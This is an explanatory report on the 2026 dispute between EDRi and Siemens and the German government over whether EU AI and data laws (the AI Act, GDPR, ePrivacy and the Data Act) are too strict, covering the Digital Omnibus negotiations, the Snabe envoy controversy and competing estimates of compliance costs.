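# European Digital Rights' reply to Siemens and Germany on whether EU data and AI rules are too strict (April 2026)

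## What EDRi told the Czech news agency, and the laws in dispute

European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a Brussels-based network of about 50 NGOs, academics and campaigners who work on privacy, surveillance and other civil liberties issues in technology. In April 2026 Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy advisor at EDRi, told the Czech news agency ČTK that EU rules on data and artificial intelligence are not overly strict and do not hamper business. She added that "simplification", the EU's name for a set of changes then under negotiation, reopens basic protections for personal data and confidential communications.

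The German government and the engineering group Siemens took the opposite view that month. Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted lighter regulation for industrial AI than for consumer AI, according to Reuters' *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026). The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026) reports that Siemens's chief executive, Roland Busch, warned that the company would prioritize the United States and China for AI investment unless the EU adapted its rules.

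EDRi was founded in 2002 and has long been funded mostly by grants from charitable foundations. It publishes positions on draft laws and lobbies EU lawmakers to adopt them. Its members Access Now and Amnesty International both contributed to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a June analysis which concludes that the changes to the AI Act weaken it and should never have been proposed. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) makes much the same case as EDRi, but it is not fully independent support because Amnesty is a member.

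Domínguez de Olazábal had worked on the changes since the Commission published them in November 2025. She wrote EDRi's early analysis of how they would affect privacy law. She and a colleague, Blue Duangdjai Tiyavorabun, told The Brussels Times in *Fewer cookies* that the changes looked like the biggest rollback of EU digital protections "in a generation".

### The argument behind the statement

She made her fullest case that spring in an article for the online magazine Tech Policy Press, written with Chiara Casati, EDRi's communications and media officer, and republished by EDRi on 15 April 2026. *Europe shouldn't "move fast and break things" with fundamental rights* (Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati, 2026) takes its title from an old Silicon Valley motto. Building quickly and fixing problems later can work for software, they write, but is dangerous with people's rights. A developer can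 repair a faulty app the following week. But personal data moves through many systems, and lenders, employers and public offices use it to make decisions. By the time anyone finds an error, the applicant may have lost the loan or the interview, and the faulty data may have spread into other systems.

For this reason they argue for rules that apply before a product reaches anyone, and they object to delay itself. If the duties for high-risk AI take effect later, companies can meanwhile launch systems for hiring or credit scoring without the risk assessments and documentation that the law will eventually require. Once an employer has built its recruitment around such a system, removing it costs far more than getting it right at the start would have. They see the same problem with sensitive data, such as health information or political views. Under the proposals, a company could argue that removing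 this data from an AI system is too difficult or costly, and the data would stay in the system.

They also argue that the proposal would leave key judgements to companies. Suppose a shop replaces a customer's name with a random code and records that "User123" looked at a pair of shoes. Current law protects that record because advertisers or analytics firms may hold other data that links it to the customer. Under the proposal, the shop could say that the record is not personal data because the shop itself cannot identify anyone. Domínguez de Olazábal (2025), in *Why Digital Omnibus puts GDPR ePrivacy at risk*, had already objected that this turns an objective definition into one that depends on what each company says it can do to identify people. Companies would make a similar judgement about whether an automated decision is "necessary" when a human could make it.

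Outsiders struggle to contest such judgements because most people, and often regulators, cannot see how a company collects and uses data. A person has to discover the harm and then challenge it without the records that would prove it. The largest technology companies have lawyers and engineers who can work with uncertain rules, while small firms and public interest groups have few. Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati therefore expect self-assessment to favour the companies that already hold the most data.

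The article supports her second claim to ČTK much better than her first. It shows how particular changes could loosen particular protections, but it gives no figures on what the rules cost businesses. Its examples are a shoe shopper, a loan applicant, a job seeker and the users of Meta's platforms, and none involves a factory. The article also appeared about a week before Busch's remarks, so it could not address them. The Meta example partly weakens the article's case, because the company announced in 2025, under the law as it stood, that it would train AI on its users' data without asking for their consent. The proposal would therefore confirm and widen an existing practice.

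They go too far in writing that the proposals were developed with limited evidence and "without any democratic consultation". The Commission did publish them without a full impact assessment. But the recitals of the mid-2026 text on AI, in the files of the Council of the EU, refer to consultations with stakeholders, and an elected Parliament has to approve every change. They also concede that clearer rules and less bureaucracy could help everyone. The remaining dispute is whether a given amendment removes paperwork or a protection, which depends on what each law does now.

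### What the four laws protect, and whom they bind

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. In a proposal that the Council of the EU circulated, the Commission says the Act aims to support innovation while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, a company or authority that uses the system in its work, has fewer duties. The Act also covers providers outside Europe that sell into the EU.

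Duties increase with risk, and the riskiest uses are banned. The European Commission's questions and answers give examples, including untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras to build databases. Emotion recognition at work and in schools is also banned, except for medical or safety reasons such as monitoring a pilot for fatigue. High-risk systems are allowed but carry the heaviest duties. Some other systems only have to disclose what they are. For example, a chatbot must make clear that it is a machine. Most everyday software, such as spam filters, has no new duties.

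A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. One is by being meant for a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing, border control or school admissions. Such a system is high-risk unless the provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow preparatory task. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people.

The other route is through Annex I, which lists sectoral laws, EU laws that each cover one kind of product. In April 2026 these included the laws on machinery, medical devices, lifts and toys. AI counts as high-risk by this route if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the sectoral law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. AI that stops a press when a hand comes near could meet both conditions, but software that plans the press's maintenance normally would not.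 The Act has no category for "industrial AI", the phrase Merz and Siemens use, so a factory system may be subject to heavy duties or none.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The provider must also show that the system complies before selling it. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this check itself, without an outside body. Self-assessment has been part of the AI Act from the beginning, and EDRi objects to its expansion.

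Under the original timetable, the high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for some systems and 2 August 2027 for others, so no company yet had to meet them when Busch and Domínguez de Olazábal spoke. Companies could already have spent money preparing or put off investments, but neither side could cite experience with the duties in force.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual, including someone who could be singled out by a device number or location trail. It applies to organisations that decide why and how to use the data (controllers) and to those that handle it on their behalf (processors). It also applies to companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor people's behaviour there.

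A controller needs one of six legal grounds for each use of personal data, of which consent is the best known. Another, "legitimate interest", lets the controller use the data without asking, unless the person's interests and rights outweigh its reasons, and the person may object. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data and to fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, such as the refusal of a loan. The GDPR does not cover purely technical data, such as a temperature reading from a turbine, but a machine log that shows which operator worked at what hour is personal data.

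The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 is older and narrower. As a directive, it works through national laws, which differ somewhat from country to country. It protects the confidentiality of communications by barring anyone from listening to, intercepting or storing another person's calls and messages without consent, unless a law allows it. It also requires the user's consent to store information on a phone or computer, or to read what is there, unless the access is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. A website can remember a shopping basket without asking, for example, but needs consent to store an advertising tracker. Cookie banners come from this rule, which applies whether or not the information counts as personal data.

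Unlike the other three laws, which limit what companies may do, the Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, requires some companies to share data. It has applied since September 2025 to connected products, from cars and household appliances to industrial machines, and gives users a right to the data their products generate. A factory that buys a connected milling machine can ask for the machine's data and have it sent to an independent repair firm. Whoever holds the data, usually the manufacturer, must provide it, with some safeguards for trade secrets. Those safeguards have been disputed from the start. Siemens and the software company SAP criticised the draft in 2023, Foo reported for Reuters in *Siemens, SAP say EU draft Data Act puts trade secrets at risk*.

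Businesses therefore have different interests in the dispute over the Data Act, because the obligations it puts on a machine's maker give rights to the factory that bought the machine. The two sides of the April exchange also focused on different laws. Busch attacked the AI Act and the Data Act, while Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati defended the AI Act, the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive and did not discuss the Data Act.

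### Two proposals of 19 November 2025

In the EU, an omnibus is a proposal that amends one or more existing laws in the name of simplification. The Commission published two on 19 November 2025, and press reports often treated them as a single "Digital Omnibus". *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for the European Parliament, treats them as separate proposals. The AI omnibus, file 2025/0359, amends the AI Act. The data omnibus, file 2025/0360, amends the GDPR, the ePrivacy rules, the Data Act and several other laws, including some on cybersecurity.

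According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), both were part of a package that also contained a data strategy and a plan for digital business wallets, and the Commission meant the whole package as a first step. A "fitness check" of the cumulative effect of EU digital law is to follow.

The Commission wanted to reduce the regulatory burden, help European AI start-ups and make Europe more competitive in a market that the United States and China dominate, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Pinsent Masons' *EU digital simplification to soften data, AI rules* quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen on making "space for innovation". On AI, the recitals of the mid-2026 text also cite a heavier compliance burden than expected, and say the changes should ease it without lowering protection.

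Merz and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, also called for less stringent digital rules at a summit in Berlin the day before the proposals came out, according to European Newsroom's *Simplification or setback*, a joint report by European news agencies. The Trump administration had attacked the EU's technology laws too, though AFP's *EU moves to delay 'high-risk' AI rules, cut cookie banners* (2025) reports that the Commission denied giving way to outside pressure. More than 120 civil society organisations had protested in a letter to the Commission, which is quoted in Agerpres' *Simplification or setback* (2025).

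As proposed, the AI omnibus was the more modest of the two. In *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, lawyers at Kennedys described it as a change to timing and procedure that left the Act's risk levels and substantive duties alone. EDRi saw the delay as a loss of protection. Both descriptions are accurate as far as they go, because postponing a duty doesn't change its wording but leaves people without its protection until it takes effect.

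The data omnibus would change the substance of the law. It would change the definition of personal data and add provisions on using such data for AI to the GDPR. *The EU digital omnibuses AI and the Amish*, by the law firm Linklaters, explains that it would also move the cookie rules that concern personal data from the ePrivacy Directive to the GDPR, with new exceptions. On the industrial side, it would merge four legal instruments on data into one, according to the European Commission's *Strategie evropské datové unie* (2025). Linklaters also notes that the proposal offers businesses no relief from the cost of checking foreign law before they send personal data abroad, which they complain about almost universally.

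### How a trilogue works, and where each file stood

The Commission can only propose laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, each settle a position on the draft. Negotiators from both then meet the Commission behind closed doors to agree a common text, in meetings called trilogues. The Council's negotiator works within a mandate from the member states' ambassadors and must ask them to widen it. Heise's *Wake-up call from industry* reports that the ambassadors were to meet on a Wednesday morning to set a new mandate on the AI file, and that a trilogue could follow within hours.

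Before a trilogue deal becomes law, Parliament and the Council must each formally adopt the text, as Loyens & Loeff's *Digital omnibus on AI agreement* (2026) points out, and the EU must then publish it.

The AI omnibus completed this process in about seven months. A trilogue on 28 April 2026 ended without agreement, and the disputed points included the treatment of products under Annex I, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, which the European Commission welcomed the same day in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The deal postponed the high-risk duties and took machinery out of the AI Act, as Siemens had asked, according to a Reuters report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act*. Because it removed machinery, the omnibus no longer fitted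 Kennedys' description of it as a change in timing and procedure. Parliament adopted the text in June. The Good Lobby (2026), a non-profit that works on lobbying, wrote in September that the omnibus might have made the rules even more complicated.

The data omnibus has moved more slowly, and the governments' position on it has shifted. Early in 2026 they were still submitting written comments, and the Council of the EU's *Additional Comments from MS on Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) contains the Czech Republic's comments on the GDPR part. A compromise draft of 15 April, the day EDRi republished the article, opposed the new GDPR clause that would authorise training AI on personal data under legitimate interest. Agence Europe (2026) noted that this was stricter than the position of the EU's data protection authorities, which had accepted the idea with safeguards.

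By October, member states had softened their position and approved a change to the GDPR that, according to *AI* (2026), a statement from the Austrian privacy group noyb, opens "massive loopholes for AI". Parliament must also agree before the change becomes law. On 26 November, Kitson (2026) still described it as a proposal in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*. He reported a survey by Ireland's Compliance Institute in which 64 per cent of 114 senior compliance professionals, all in financial services, opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent. The sample is small and comes from one industry in one country, but the respondents' job is to apply the rules inside companies.

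## What Siemens and the German government said was wrong with the rules

Siemens and the German government made their case at the Hannover Messe, a large industrial trade fair that Chancellor Merz opened on 19 April 2026. In his speech, Merz promised to push for easier AI rules and, if possible, to free industrial AI from a "too narrow corset", in the translation given by Heise's *Chancellor Merz*. Edinger's *Der Kanzler und das KI-»Korsett«* (2026) gives the German word as "Korsett". Rinke and Burger of Reuters translated it as a straitjacket, which is harsher. Merz argued that Brussels had planned the rules years earlier without foreseeing how widely companies would use AI. The German Federal Government's English summary of the speech, *Hannover Messe creates solutions for the challenges of the future* (2026), includes his remarks on productivity but leaves out the promise about AI rules.

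Busch gave his interview to Bloomberg at the same fair. In the version The Star published, he said that most of Siemens's €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden. He said the AI Act and the Data Act "miss the mark" because they treat industrial AI like consumer applications and add oversight where sectoral laws already apply. He called it "complete nonsense" to treat machine data like personal data. He also thought the changes the Commission had proposed in November were too small to make much difference.

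On 20 April Merz spoke again, to the companies in "Made for Germany", an investment initiative that Busch had helped to start. He said the greatest potential for AI in Germany probably lay in the data of small and medium-sized companies, if they used it together, and that his government was open to changing the GDPR or other laws to make that possible. The official text, *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz* (2026), does not mention the AI Act. A month later he told ZVEI, the association of the electrical and digital industry, that Germans should talk more about data security and less about data protection (*Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz*, May 2026, in the government's bulletin).

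His digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the fair that the Council's version of the AI omnibus did not go far enough (Wildberger 2026, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger*). He wanted the AI Act to contain no duplicate requirements for high-risk AI, especially in industries that other laws already regulate.

The German federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026) set out its formal position on 21 April in a written reply to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states. It wanted real simplification without lowering the AI Act's level of protection. It also said companies in heavily regulated industries should be able to prove compliance through the procedures they already use, partly because it feared bottlenecks at the outside bodies that check products.

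Other requests in the same reply had little to do with factories. The government had pressed to delete some uses from Annex III, the list that includes hiring and credit scoring. It wanted to abolish the separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights that some deployers must carry out, and considered the GDPR's impact assessment sufficient. It also wanted the Commission to state that simple statistical models, such as linear or logistic regression, are not AI under the Act. Banks have long used logistic regression to score loan applicants, so that statement could take some credit scoring out of the Act. These requests are hard to reconcile with the promise to keep the level of protection. They would affect the job seekers and loan applicants whom Domínguez de Olazábal and Casati wrote about, even though Merz and Busch spoke in Hanover about industry.

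### From "toxic" in 2025 to "we lag behind" in 2026

Busch had already made this complaint in July 2025, when he and Christian Klein, the chief executive of SAP, gave a joint interview to the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung. Busch said the AI Act was a key reason Europe was falling behind, according to Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025). Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* reports that he called the Data Act "toxic" for digital business models. He also said that Europe was sitting on a "treasure trove" of data it could not yet use, and that it did not lack computing capacity. Klein warned against simply copying the American approach.

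Before the final talks on the AI omnibus in May 2026, both men signed an open letter with the heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral AI and Nokia. According to Heise, they asked for AI rules without overlapping procedures and for better protection of intellectual property. They also wanted changes to competition and merger law so that European companies could grow larger, which suggests that they saw other obstacles besides AI regulation.

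By August the EU had taken machinery out of the AI Act, and Busch had shifted his emphasis to the pace of lawmaking. Trend's *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (2026) reports his argument that a law such as the AI Act or the Data Act takes perhaps two years to pass, while AI models may advance six or eight times in that period. "We always lag behind", he said of the EU's lawmaking. Two years is about right for the Data Act but too short for the AI Act, which took more than three from proposal to entry into force. However, the change Siemens wanted for machinery took only about seven months. The speed of AI development is a good reason to keep technical detail out of legislation, but it is not a basis for deciding which duties to drop.

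These statements contain three claims: that the AI Act regulates some products twice, that EU law treats machine data wrongly, and that the rules drive investment out of Europe. Each claim needs different evidence, and a person could accept one and reject the others.

### The same product under two laws

The machine press that uses AI to stop when a hand comes near is the clearest example of the complaint about double regulation. Machinery law already requires the manufacturer to assess the press's dangers, reduce them and document the result. The AI Act, as it stood in April, required the manufacturer to do this again for the AI system. If the two laws use different terms or technical standards, engineers have to do similar work twice. A shortage of qualified inspectors can then delay the sale, and the extra work may not make the press any safer.

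This is the most persuasive of the three claims, because lawmakers can remove duplicate procedures and keep the safety requirements. But it supports a narrower change than the one Merz described. "Industrial AI" could also include software that rates factory workers' performance. The AI Act treats such software as high-risk because it affects people's jobs, which machinery law does not address.

At the fair, Siemens launched the Eigen Engineering Agent, an AI system that writes automation code, sets up configurations and checks its own output. The company said the agent could raise productivity by up to 50 per cent. Double regulation would not normally affect it because, like software that plans maintenance, it is not usually a safety component.

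The TÜV Association, which represents German testing companies, opposed moving AI requirements into separate product laws. It warned of a patchwork that would weaken European industry, Heise reports. Its members earn money from testing products, so they, like Siemens, have a commercial interest in the outcome.

### Who may use the data from a machine

Siemens made its fullest argument about machine data in its position paper *The Data Act* (22 June 2026). It argues that machine makers and factories are both businesses and have long settled access to data in contracts. It says the Data Act overrides those contracts in favour of the customer. A maker needs the customer's agreement to use even non-personal data from machines it made, and if some customers refuse, the maker has gaps in the data it needs to train AI. Siemens therefore wants the EU to exclude dealings between businesses from the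 Act's data-sharing rules. It also considers the Act's rules on switching cloud providers unsuitable for customised industrial software.

The paper goes further than Busch by saying that the Act treats product data "even stricter than personal data". This is correct in one respect, because the Data Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's "legitimate interest", so the maker of a machine can use non-personal data from it only under a contract with the user. But the GDPR imposes many duties that the Data Act does not, such as informing people, deleting their data in time and answering their objections. A machine maker also usually has a contract with its customer already and can add a clause on data, although this is harder when a dealer sells the machine or the first owner resells it.

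Busch's statement that the EU treats machine data in the same way as personal data is a poor description of the law. The Data Act sets rules on which company may use a machine's data, whether or not the data concerns a person.

Whoever owns, rents or leases a product has a right to the data that the maker can readily get from it, free of charge and in the same quality as the maker has it. If the data goes to a repair firm or another company instead, the maker may charge that company a reasonable price. Since 12 September 2026, makers have also had to design new products so that users can get the data directly where technically feasible. Very small manufacturers are generally exempt. The maker does not have to hand over conclusions it has drawn from the data with its own complex software.

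To protect its trade secrets, the maker must identify the secret data and agree confidentiality measures with the user. If the user refuses the measures or breaks them, the maker can withhold the data. It can refuse a request outright only in exceptional cases, by showing that serious economic damage is highly likely despite the measures. It must give written reasons and notify a national authority, and the user can challenge the refusal. The data omnibus would also let the maker refuse if there is a high risk that the secrets will reach companies in countries with weaker legal protection, or companies that those companies control.

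Siemens considers this inadequate because nobody can take back a secret once a competitor has it. The concern is fair, and a court case years later may be little help. But the company wants a very broad exemption, covering all data from which someone could work out a trade secret, unless the two sides agree otherwise. Detailed machine readings nearly always reveal something about the machine's design, so a maker could use this exemption to refuse most requests.

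The paper also asks why anyone would invest in industrial AI if competitors can get the data. The Act already forbids users, and the companies they choose to share the data with, from using it to develop a competing machine. It does allow them to compete in services such as repair and maintenance. Siemens could lose business there, but the factory would have more repair firms to choose from. Siemens's proposed amendments would remove much of the customer's control and give the maker more freedom, including to pass non-personal machine data to third parties for "legitimate" commercial purposes.

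Siemens's claim that foreign competitors can freely use machine data to train AI is less convincing. The Data Act applies to connected products sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based. A Chinese company that sells a milling machine in Stuttgart has the same duties as a German one, and Siemens can use data from machines in Texas under American rules. Foreign companies with most of their customers outside Europe do have an advantage, because less of their data comes under the Act.

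### Vibration readings and an operator's log

A machine tool in a medium-sized factory can produce data under both laws. Suppose a sensor records vibration in its spindle, the rotating part that holds the cutting tool, because a change may show that a bearing is wearing out. The readings are about a machine rather than a person, so the GDPR normally does not apply. Under the Data Act, the factory can have them sent to a repair firm, which can use them to predict when the bearing will fail but not to design a rival machine tool. The maker needs a contract with the factory to train its own prediction software on the readings.

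The same machine also logs that operator 417 signed in at 6.02, raised the cutting speed at 6.40 and stopped the machine at 7.15. The factory has a list that connects the number to an employee, so for the factory the log is personal data. The factory needs a legal ground to use the log and must tell its workers what it records. The Data Act does not override the GDPR, so the factory also needs a legal ground to give the log to the repair firm if the firm asks for it.

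Difficulties arise when someone combines the two records, because the vibration data can then become information about a person. For example, a burst of vibration at 7.14 may show that operator 417 damaged the tool. In a workshop with only one operator, the vibration data alone might reveal how that person works. For most maintenance, though, the repair firm does not need to know who was at the machine, so the factory can remove the operator's number and make the times less exact before it sends the data.

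Modern trains and buildings contain thousands of sensors, and Siemens says in its paper that it must check each signal, including whether the signal contains personal data. It expects this to require "millions of discrete reviews" across tens of thousands of products and eventually lead to fewer sensors. The burden is real, but the estimate looks high. Products of the same model have the same sensors, so one review could often cover all of them, although customised trains and buildings would need more work. The paper doesn't estimate what the reviews would cost.

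Busch therefore has a point about mixed data, where companies must spend time separating personal data from the rest. His comparison with personal data fails for vibration readings alone, where his dispute is with the rights the Data Act gives customers. Merz's position is also further from Siemens's than the two men's joint appearances suggest. He wants smaller companies to make better use of their data together, and the right to obtain that data from a machine's maker could help them.

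### Whether the rules are moving Siemens's money

Work on AI is easier to move than a factory. If European rules make it slower to launch a product or harder to collect data, a company may develop and test the product with American or Chinese customers first. Those countries then gain engineers and experience, and Europe falls behind even if no factory closes. This is the strongest version of Busch's claim about investment, and he is in a position to act on it.

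The €1 billion is weak evidence that the rules have moved investment, though. The Star says most of the money is going to the United States, while All About Industries, a trade publication, says a large portion "could" go there and also that Siemens had announced the investment "at home". Neither article breaks the sum down by country, year or purpose. Without those figures and Siemens's plans from before the rules, nobody can tell how much money the rules have moved.

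Siemens also has ordinary business reasons to invest in the United States. The country was already its largest market, and Siemens profits from high demand there for AI data centre equipment, according to Trend. In recent years Siemens paid about $15 billion for two software companies based there, Altair and Dotmatics, more than ten times the sum Busch mentioned in Hanover. Altair was founded in 1985, long before any of the disputed laws.

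China attracts Siemens because it has about six million manufacturers, which the government is pressing to adopt AI quickly. About three weeks before the Hanover fair, Siemens held a summit in Beijing for more than 2,000 customers and partners, according to All About Industries. It presented 26 products for the Chinese market and expanded its partnership with the cloud company Alibaba. In August Busch himself attributed China's success partly to strong engineers and companies that adopt new technology fast.

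China also restricts sending data abroad, though Siemens benefits from exceptions. Busch also said that some Chinese partners hesitated to share the real factory data that Siemens needs to train its models. So factories withhold data even where the Data Act does not apply, perhaps to protect their production methods, much as Siemens wants to protect its designs. This makes it harder to blame European law for every gap in the training data.

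Moving development abroad would not free Siemens from the rules either, since both Acts cover products sold in the EU even if they were developed elsewhere. The company would gain only if it sold the product elsewhere first or kept it out of Europe.

Siemens was still investing in Germany. In his speech at the fair, Wildberger praised an industrial AI data centre in Munich that Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia had built with Siemens and SAP in what he called record time. Almost 130 companies in "Made for Germany" had announced plans to invest around €800 billion in the country, according to the German Federal Government's *Technological progress and digital transformation* (2026). Some of these planned investments may cover projects that the companies would have carried out anyway. Merz thanked Busch for the initiative on the day newspapers carried Busch's warning about the United States.

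German industry does not appear slow to use AI. Edinger cites a survey by the network equipment maker Cisco in which 65 per cent of industrial companies in Germany used AI in production, compared with 56 per cent worldwide. Cisco sells to such companies, and using AI is different from developing it. Neither the survey nor the Busch interview shows whether Siemens would develop more in Germany under lighter rules.

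### Siemens's chair becomes an EU envoy

On 3 June 2026, four weeks after the deal that took machinery out of the AI Act, the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its special envoy for industrial AI. Snabe, a Danish businessman, has chaired Siemens's supervisory board since 2018. As in other German companies, this board appoints and oversees the executives who run the business day to day, including Busch.

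The post is unpaid and lasts until 31 March 2027. Snabe advises the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Commissioner Virkkunen, and is to write a report with recommendations, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*. He suspended his board roles at Google Cloud and C3.ai, an American company that sells AI software to businesses, but remained chair of Siemens.

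Haeck (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*, reported that Snabe's appointment as AI envoy caused a backlash in Brussels. On 10 June four campaign groups, including Transparency International EU and Corporate Europe Observatory, asked the Commission to revoke it. The letter they signed, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), points out that Siemens had recently lobbied to take products under sectoral laws out of the AI Act and spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying the EU. Snabe also still owned C3.ai shares worth more than $4 million. His work as envoy includes data centres, and he sat on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment to them, and of Temasek, a Singaporean investment company with stakes in Amazon, Nvidia, Tencent and Alibaba.

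The letter argues that Snabe could not be impartial even with strict safeguards, but it does not accuse him of having used the post to help any of these companies. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that 41 centre-left members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to publish his declaration of interests and its assessment of the conflict. They added that the interests of one large company are not the same as those of European industry as a whole, a point that the dispute over the Data Act supports.

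The Commission replied that it had assessed Snabe's interests thoroughly before the appointment and found no conflict, and that it needed expertise its own staff did not have to the same extent. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place* (2026) reports that the Commission had also arranged safeguards for the period after he leaves the post. A spokesperson, Balazs Ujvari, refused to describe them, citing data protection. He said that the AI Act was already in force and that Snabe would work only on innovation, not on legislation, according to Cuomo's *The EU does not view the activities of the newly appointed special* (2026).

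That answer does not fit well with the Commission's announcement, which gives Snabe a role in making technological innovation and the EU's "legislative framework" coherent. It also leaves out the data omnibus, which governments and Parliament were still working on. Siemens published its demands for changes to the Data Act less than three weeks after the appointment. Snabe may have stayed out of the matter, but outsiders cannot check this while the safeguards are secret.

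In August the Commission declined to release documents from its assessment, again on privacy grounds, Borak (2026) reported in *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser*. The campaigners had still received no reply to their letter by 10 September, when the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry. Corporate Europe Observatory said the appointment "undoubtedly" broke the Commission's ethics rules, according to Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026) in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*. In the inquiry, the Ombudsman asked only that the Commission answer the letter, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), a case page of 12 November,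 covers a complaint by four civil society organisations about the alleged conflict itself. In a similar case in 2015, the Ombudsman found that the Commission had failed to deal with concerns about Edmund Stoiber, a German politician who advised its then president, Jean-Claude Juncker.

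## Evidence on whether EU data and AI rules hold business back

Companies spend money complying with EU rules, and the GDPR reduced some kinds of digital business in its first years. Domínguez de Olazábal's claim that the rules do not hamper business is therefore wrong if she meant that they cost companies nothing. Her claim is better supported if she meant that the rules explain little of Europe's gap with the United States and China. There is also little evidence so far that the AI Act has reduced investment. Whether rules cost money, reduce investment or innovation, or explain the gap are separate questions, and both sides often answer one with evidence about another.

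### What the Commission's €5 billion counts

The Commission estimates that its two omnibus proposals would save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. The German AI Association (2026), which represents AI companies, treats this sum as a sign of how much the rules burden start-ups and smaller firms, but most of it is unrelated to AI. According to an annex to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the total consists of three years of recurring savings and about €1 billion of one-off savings, at the top of the Commission's range.

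| Proposed change | Business savings by 2029 |
|---|---|
| Fewer cookie banners | €2.46 billion |
| Lighter rules for custom-made cloud services | €1.02 billion |
| No duty on companies to ensure staff understand AI | €0.67 billion |
| Later start for high-risk AI duties | €0.61 billion |
| One portal for reporting cybersecurity incidents | €0.12 billion |
| Everything else | €0.17 billion |

The European Commission's *Digital package*, a page of questions and answers, calls the €5 billion total "one-off savings", although about four fifths of it would recur each year. Nearly half of the total would come from dropping cookie banners, which the Commission expects about half of European websites to be able to do. The AI items make up about a quarter. The total excludes the disputed change to the definition of personal data because the Commission could not put a figure on it.

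The Commission counted the savings from its Digital Omnibus but not the costs, according to *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), an analysis by the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank. For example, it counted the €223 million a year that companies would save by no longer having to make sure their staff understand AI, but not what governments and the Commission would spend on promoting such training instead. Even the German AI Association wanted lawmakers to keep this duty and clarify it. The estimate also leaves out anything companies might gain from clearer law. The Jacques Delors Centre doubts they would gain much, because the EU's data protection authorities expect the new definition of personal data to create more uncertainty.

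Even at the top of the range, the recurring savings are about €1.3 billion a year, less than 0.01% of the EU's economic output. By comparison, Eunews (2026) reports that the Commission expected all the simplification proposals it had made by mid-2026, on every subject, to save more than €18 billion a year. The digital proposals would leave most duties in place, so the small saving doesn't prove that the rules cost companies little. But less paperwork alone would do little for growth. To do more, the data omnibus would have to let companies use data in ways they cannot now, and EDRi sees the loss of protection in those new uses.

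### How €150 billion became €500 billion

In March 2026 almost 50 industry associations, including Germany's ZVEI, cited a much larger number. Their letter, DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), says compliance may now cost around €500 billion a year across the EU economy. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association in Brussels, produced the figure itself.

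DIGITALEUROPE started from an estimate of €150 billion for 2014, which it took from a 2024 report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission. Funcas (2025), a Spanish research foundation, describes the €150 billion as what businesses spend on paperwork. DIGITALEUROPE then asked its members how their legal and compliance costs in Europe had changed in the past year. Of the 104 answers in its *Membership Survey* (2025), 22 per cent reported no increase, 37 per cent an increase of 10 per cent and 32 per cent an increase of 20 per cent. The average increase was about 12 per cent. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) calculated that costs would now exceed €500 billion if they had risen at that rate every year since 2014.

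The survey does not show that they did. One year's answers from 104 members of a technology association are very weak evidence of what bakeries, banks and steelworks paid over the previous decade. The letter to lawmakers describes the method differently, as adjusting the 2014 estimate to the current size of the economy. The EU economy has grown by about half since 2014, before adjusting for inflation, so that method would give roughly €230 billion.

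Eunews reports that the Commission's target of cutting companies' administrative costs by a quarter amounts to €37.5 billion, so the Commission still appears to put the total at about €150 billion. All these totals cover EU law in general, and nobody has separated out the share from data and AI rules. The same is true of the figure in ITIF's *EU Regulatory Hurdles Cost European Businesses About $176 Billion per Year* (2026), which includes environmental and human rights rules. ITIF is a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies.

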